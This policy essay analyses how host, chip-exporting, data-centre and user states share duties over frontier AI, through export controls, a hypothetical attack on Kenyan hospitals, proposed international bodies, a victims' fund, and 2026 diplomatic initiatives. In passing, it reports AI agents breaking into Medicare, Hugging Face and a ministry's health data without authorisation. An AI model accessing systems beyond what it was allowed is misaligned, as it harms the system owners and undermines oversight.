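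This law favours terms that protect everyone. The Netherlands could argue that it protects human life by refusing chipmaking machines to any factory that supplies unsupervised frontier developers, provided it treated careless French and Chinese buyers the same way. A ban meant to keep another country's chip industry behind would be harder to defend.

Each of these governments could commit to asking its companies for the information they are best placed to provide. TSMC knows who designed each chip it makes. The November rule already requires a US licence for some transfers when the designer is neither approved nor authorised, and Taiwan could make a similar check under its own law. South Korea could look for unusual orders of high-bandwidth memory, which the US rule on data centres does not cover. The Dutch and Japanese governments could ask which factory will use a machine and whether the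 factory checks its own customers.

### Whether controls slow dangerous development

Opponents argue that chip controls defeat their own purpose:

1. Controls make US chips harder to get and less reliable to depend on.
2. Foreign buyers therefore turn to rival chip makers, which use the money to improve.
3. Once the rivals catch up, controls no longer hold anyone back.
4. So controls speed up the development they are supposed to slow.

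In 1998 Congress put American communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. A former congressman who voted for the change argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that foreign manufacturers responded by building and advertising satellites without American parts. He fears that export controls on AI chips will have the same effect. By his figures, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

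Huawei's growth is evidence for the second premise, but chip counts are a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, which suggests it is still far from catching up. Controls also cannot be the only reason for the growth, since US officials were approving hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese companies during the same months. Satellite makers elsewhere did not need anything as hard to replace as ASML's lithography machines.

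The best evidence that controls have some effect is how hard Chinese companies try to get around them. They would have little reason to rent American chips in Malaysia or pay smugglers if they could buy equally good ones at home. But the best US model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, so leaky controls did not leave Chinese developers far behind. We can't infer from that gap what tighter controls would have done.

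Export controls probably reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers over the next few years, but strengthen Nvidia's rivals later. Slowing Chinese developers does not necessarily slow dangerous development, because the January rule gives US customers priority for chips, and the agents that broke into Medicare and Hugging Face belonged to an American developer.

Safety terms are less likely to drive buyers away than a refusal to sell, because buyers can meet them. At the H100's release price, the Malaysian order would cost about $680 million. If inspections and model tests added $10 million, the company would pay about 1.5% more. It would probably accept that rather than switch to slower chips, but it might not if Huawei offered equally good chips without conditions.

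## How other states share the duty and could enforce it

Most states neither host a frontier developer nor supply anything that goes into an AI chip. Some have data centres, and the rest only use the models. All of these states have smaller duties than the host and exporting states, but a strong interest in making those states fulfil theirs.

### An attack on five hospitals in Kenya

Suppose criminals rent access to an American company's model, which runs on Nvidia chips in a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Nobody knows where the criminals live. From Monday to Friday they use the model to shut down one public hospital in Kenya each day, and each hospital loses $1 million. Three more facts matter:

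- The developer never tested whether the model could attack hospital software, and US law did not require it to.
- The data centre's operator reported the suspicious customer to the UAE authorities on Monday night, but they did not cut the customer off until Friday night.
- The attacks used a flaw that the software's maker had fixed months earlier. Kenya's health ministry had not installed the fix.

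| Government | Control | Contribution | Benefit | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Could make the developer test the model | Allowed the release without tests and licensed the chips | Taxes, jobs and strategic advantage | Most effective before the attack; can afford to pay |
| UAE | Could cut the customer off | Let the customer carry on for four days | Investment and income from the data centre | Most effective during the attack; can afford to pay |
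| Taiwan | None once the chips had left | Let its industry supply the chips, with no warning of this use | Income from making chips | Can pay, but could not stop the attack |
| Kenya | Could secure its own hospitals | Left the flaw open | Uses AI models | Could install a fix cheaply, but has less money for repairs |

Three of the four governments have a duty based on control. These duties do not compete, because each government controls something different. The United States should have acted before the release, the UAE on Monday night, and Kenya when the fix came out.

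Dividing the contributions is harder. If testing had led the developer to block such attacks, all five hospitals would have escaped harm, preventing $5 million in damage. If the UAE had acted overnight, it would have protected four hospitals and prevented $4 million in damage. Kenya's fix would also have prevented the full $5 million. These sums add up to $14 million, almost three times the actual damage, so a government's share cannot simply be the damage it could have prevented.

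Kenya could avoid this problem under a rule like the one for launching states in space law, which would let it claim the full amount from either the United States or the UAE. Under the general law of state responsibility, it might receive less because its own negligence contributed to the damage. The reduction is fair for the ministry's losses but not for the patients', since they had no say in when the ministry updated its software.

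The United States should bear the largest share because it could have acted first, and its failure to require tests endangered every country where people use the software the model can attack. But Kenya would have an easier legal claim against the UAE, which knew about the attack and did nothing for four days, much as Albania knew about the mines in the Corfu Channel. Taiwan owes little or nothing for this attack.

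### What remains for data-centre states and users

A state with data centres should make operators identify their large customers, protect the buildings and act on credible reports within hours. Since July 2026, when the United States stopped requiring licences for some companies in the UAE, more of the checking has depended on UAE officials. They cannot judge how dangerous a customer is without knowing what the model can do, so the state that hosts the developer must tell them.

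States that only use the models owe less than states that host developers or export chips. Kenya, for example, has to act against criminals on its territory when it knows about them. It should also secure its public hospitals and have someone ready to receive warnings and report attacks quickly. Due diligence takes a state's means into account, so Kenya does not have to build a testing institute like Britain's. Norway has no leading developer either, but it is rich enough to help pay for evaluators that poorer countries can use.

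### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Member states would agree on minimum standards, and the organization would check whether each country's laws and regulators applied them. National regulators would deal with the companies, so a developer would not have to show its secrets to foreign officials. A country without inspectors could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf.

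Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and they could also stop exporting chips to it. A violator would therefore lose customers and could lose its supply of chips.

Sanctions often fail because each country wants the others to bear the burden of enforcing them. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. If the UAE lost its certificate and Singapore kept buying from it, Singapore would, after some notice, lose its own. States would then have to work together to avoid enforcing the rules.

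The proposal borrows from international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The money-laundering body, the Financial Action Task Force, had only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar on its blacklist in 2025. Cutting off the United States would be much harder, because it and China have most of the world's AI compute and produce most of its notable models. If the other states refused American and Chinese AI, they would probably hurt themselves more than they hurt either country. The threat of being cut off would work only if the United States joined, and it would probably not qualify today because its federal rules are mostly voluntary.

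Members would also have to decide which goods the import ban covers. If tea counts as having American AI in its supply chain because its Kenyan grower writes invoices with an American chatbot, the ban could cover almost all trade. A narrower definition would be more practical, but companies would try to get around it. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid it by developing a dangerous model for its army or intelligence services.

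### An agency backed by chip suppliers

Belfield would apply pressure only through chip imports. Like the IAEA, his International AI Agency would both spread the benefits of AI and check that countries follow agreed safeguards. It could grow out of the existing network of national testing institutes, starting with shared tests and moving on to monitoring and trial inspections of data centres.

Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified that state's rules for frontier AI. Suppliers would first register every advanced chip by number, then track its owners and audit a random selection of chips, and later add security features to the chips. They would make supply depend on the agency's certificate only after these steps.

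The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could start the agreement by themselves. If the UAE broke its terms, it would lose access only to new chips, so the penalty would take several years to have its full effect.

The United States has much less to fear from such an agreement. Taiwan could refuse to make chips for American companies, but it relies on American weapons. The Netherlands could refuse to sell lithography machines, but ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego. The agreement therefore works well for supervising countries that buy chips but poorly for the United States, the largest host of frontier developers.

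Belfield accepts that his plan would be much less attractive if developers no longer needed huge concentrations of chips, for example because of better algorithms or because they could spread training over many sites. Chinese chips good enough to export would also weaken it. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

### A treaty that takes effect when danger appears

A government that refuses to slow down now might still promise to stop if something specific happens. In a conditional safety treaty, states would agree on a danger sign in advance, such as a model that can do AI research without human help. If independent testers found it, every party would halt training runs above an agreed size until the testers were satisfied. The treaty wouldn't require anyone to slow down before then, and because all parties would stop together, it would partly answer the objection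 that a careful host will lose its lead to a careless rival.

The United States and China would both have to join the treaty, because their companies do nearly all frontier training. If one seriously violated it, the other could suspend it. Suspension would be a bad penalty for a dangerous training run, because it would allow more of them. Cutting off access to foreign chips would be safer, but it would work better against China than against the United States.

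Secret training would defeat the treaty. If inspectors visited a random tenth of all large data centres each month, a forbidden two-month training run would have an 81% chance of escaping both rounds of inspection. If they visited half, it would still have a 25% chance, even if inspectors recognised every forbidden run they saw.

A developer could also avoid the tests that might reveal the danger sign. The parties would have to decide who runs the tests, and how often, before anyone knows whose model will fail.

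### A fund for victims

None of these three proposals would pay for the Kenyan hospitals. Tran's work on compensation suggests pooling the cost of cross-border harm, so that victims would not have to prove which government was at fault.

A similar system exists for oil spills. The shipowner's insurer pays first, up to a limit. If that is not enough, an international fund pays more, up to a higher limit. The fund gets its money from companies in member states that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea.

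An AI fund could charge cloud companies for the chips they use. At one cent an hour for each of a million chips, it would collect about $88 million a year, enough to cover the losses from seventeen attacks like the one in Kenya. Companies with poor test results should pay a higher rate, or they might treat the charge as permission to be careless.

The fund would work best if the states with most of the chips joined. It could start without them if member states charged AI companies for business done in those member states. A company that refused to pay would lose the right to sell there. The fund would not pay victims in countries that had not joined.

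A large enough disaster would empty the fund, and hospitals would still have to show that an AI model caused their losses. The biggest host states might also decline to join. The United States is not a member of the oil-spill fund, and in China the fund's rules apply only to Hong Kong. But joining an AI fund would not require a government to admit that it had broken the law, so this is probably the easiest of the four proposals to start.

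### The Stubb–Støre call and the Paris Call

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal on frontier AI. It had the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The full text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three sets of requests:

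- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

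The leaders make the same requests of all governments, Iceland as much as the United States. They ask nothing specific of host or exporting states and do not mention chips. Some requests still depend on host states. A company can promise to test its own models, but only a government can require its competitors to test theirs. A meeting about a dangerous new capability can take place only if the developer or its government tells the others that the capability exists.

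The appeal is not binding and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. None of the four main host states (the United States, China, Britain and France) was among the original signatories. The UAE, Kenya and the Netherlands signed. The Netherlands is the only signatory that could block the supply of advanced AI chips by itself.

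In November, France launched its own initiative, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its participants accept a "common responsibility" and note that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that each participant is to take on responsibilities that fit its role. Developers promised to disclose known risks, give independent experts access and be able to shut their systems down. Policymakers promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

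This promise matters to Kenya because governments have not yet agreed on who should pay for such harm. But the Paris Call, which gives policymakers different roles from developers and researchers, does not distinguish host states from other states. Six countries signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Leaders from Britain and Japan took part without signing. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the United States is not on the list.

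### The UN and US resistance

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea of a new institution. Elbalad News' *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة* reports that he also welcomed the first brief from the UN's independent scientific panel on AI and invited experts from the leading developers to contribute to its work. The panel can help governments agree on the facts but cannot inspect developers.

Supporters disagree about where a stronger body should sit. Stubb says he would prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays a Politico report. He is open to other arrangements because some governments might reject a plan just for being under the UN. Støre hopes that the G7 and G20 will take up the subject.

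President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States would reject any globalist scheme to control AI, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, citing the Wall Street Journal. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress did not justify restricting AI through new global governance structures. The administration had already complained in its 2025 AI plan, quoted in Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, that many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or reflected the influence of Chinese companies.

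According to reporter.gr, the countries pressing hardest for global rules mostly use AI and do not host the leading companies. Limits are easier to demand when they mainly restrict another country's industry. But several American developers also want global rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN that the biggest decisions should not be left to laboratories in San Francisco.

A future president might be more willing, but the US Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds vote. If every senator voted, the 56 Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans to join them.

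### The US–China talks

The United States has been more willing to talk to China. After a summit in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Their announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe a bilateral channel, so neither government promised to warn a third country such as Kenya.

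The next exchange was due in November, when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said before the trip that the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the incident channel.

Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally about keeping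 AI under human control. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* notes that this account did not mention AI chips, although Washington had tightened its chip rules three days earlier.

The planned US-China channel for AI incidents will be of little use until each government learns of incidents at its own companies. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that each government would first need to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Triolo thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to a website might be enough, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. If an American agent copied health statistics from a Chinese ministry, as one did in Australia, the United States might have to warn China under Triolo's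 test but probably not under Chan's.

### What Kenya could do without a treaty

After the attack on its hospitals, Kenya could send the US government a formal protest. This takes little effort and would put the US government on notice before the next attack, but it could still ignore the protest.

Kenya could also claim compensation, but the International Court of Justice cannot decide a case between two states unless both have consented. The United States gave notice in 1985, during its dispute with Nicaragua, that it was withdrawing its general consent. China, France and the UAE have no general consent in force. Britain's general consent excludes disputes with Commonwealth members, including Kenya. A treaty can also give the court jurisdiction, but none does so for AI.

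A state that won its case might still be unable to enforce the judgment. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States owed Nicaragua compensation. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and in 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which wanted better relations with Washington, dropped the case.

An advisory opinion would be easier to get, because the General Assembly can request one from the International Court of Justice without the host state's consent, as it did on climate change after a campaign led by Vanuatu. Kenya could ask the other signatories of the Stubb–Støre call to support a request for an opinion on host states' duties. The opinion would not bind the United States, but it would make it harder for any government to claim that international law does not cover AI.

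International law also allows countermeasures, in which a state that has suffered a breach suspends one of its own obligations to the offender, such as a promise in a trade agreement, to make the offender comply. The state must first ask the offender to comply, and its response must be proportionate and peaceful. If Kenya, for example, took countermeasures against the United States and a court later found that the United States had broken no duty, Kenya would itself have broken the law. That risk is high because the United States does not accept a general duty of due diligence in cyberspace.

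Kenya's countermeasures would also do little damage. A tariff on $10 million of American goods would barely affect the United States, which could reply with a far larger one. Several countries acting together would have more effect, but lawyers disagree about whether states not injured by the breach may join in. In 2019 Estonia said they may do so in response to cyberattacks, while France said they may not.

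Kenya can decide which AI services may operate in its market without proving any breach. But if a developer earned $50 million of its $50 billion revenue there, a ban would cost it only 0.1% of its sales. Kenyan doctors would lose access to the model, while criminals abroad could still use it against Kenyans. The EU's market is large enough for developers to take its conditions seriously. Smaller countries could adopt the same conditions, which companies could meet at little extra cost.

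The United States could retaliate against any of these steps by cutting off Kenya's access to American models. After the June order against Anthropic, it does not have to threaten this, because a minister in Nairobi considering a legal claim will already wonder whether the hospitals might lose their model. This fear also affects richer countries. Singapore signed the Stubb–Støre call, but its data centres need American chips, and since November many of its companies have needed a US licence to get them.

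Kenya could protect itself by keeping an open-weight model on its own machines. The model would only need to keep essential services running during a dispute, even if it was weaker than the best American one. A model from a second country would also help, though Kenya would then depend partly on that country.

### Whether special duties entrench the powerful

Some governments may fear that recognising special duties would make the strongest states even stronger:

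1. To carry out special duties, host and exporting states need the power to inspect companies, stop releases and refuse chips.
2. The same power lets them decide who else gets advanced AI.
3. If other states recognise the duties, this power looks more legitimate.
4. So special duties entrench the states that bear them.

Other states have reason to worry about how countries with special responsibilities will behave. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council received a special role in keeping the peace along with a veto, which the United States later used to protect itself in its dispute with Nicaragua. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons but not in the five recognised nuclear powers. Those five promised to pursue disarmament, but more than half a century later they all still have nuclear weapons.

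A duty to control chip exports can give the exporting state more power over other states, because a state that may refuse a careless buyer can also refuse a competitor and call it careless. This is less true of a duty to test models, since a law that makes a Californian company test its models gives Washington no new power over Kenya. The United States also used its power over foreign users in June without accepting any duty to them. If other states refused to recognise the duty, the United States would still have that power, and they would lose a standard for criticising its use.

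The third premise is more troubling because a government can use a recognised duty as an excuse. Other states can guard against this by recognising the duty only on certain conditions. They could require the host to let foreign evaluators observe some of its tests, and require an exporter to give written reasons for refusing to supply chips. The buyer could then appeal to a panel on which exporting states did not have a majority.

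Trager and colleagues would include both states with frontier AI and states without it on their proposed organization's board, partly to prevent anyone from using the organization for unrelated political ends. The International Civil Aviation Organization similarly reserves some council seats for the states most important to air transport and others for regional balance. It audits the safety oversight of both large and small members.

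An AI body could require each new standard to win two majorities, one among host and exporting states and one among all other states. Neither group could then impose a standard on the other, but the host and exporting states could block one they found too strict. Inspections and incident warnings should therefore not depend on a vote.

Host states might refuse these terms because foreign inspectors could steal their developers' secrets. Under the certification plan, international staff would mainly check the national regulator's work, which reduces that risk but also means they see less of the developers' work.

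A host might still accept some outside supervision for commercial reasons. Foreign customers would have less incentive to look for alternatives if Washington had to give reasons and face an appeal when it cut them off. At a summit in December, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, and that Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous. Mistral and ASML agreed at the summit to develop computing capacity in Europe, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026).
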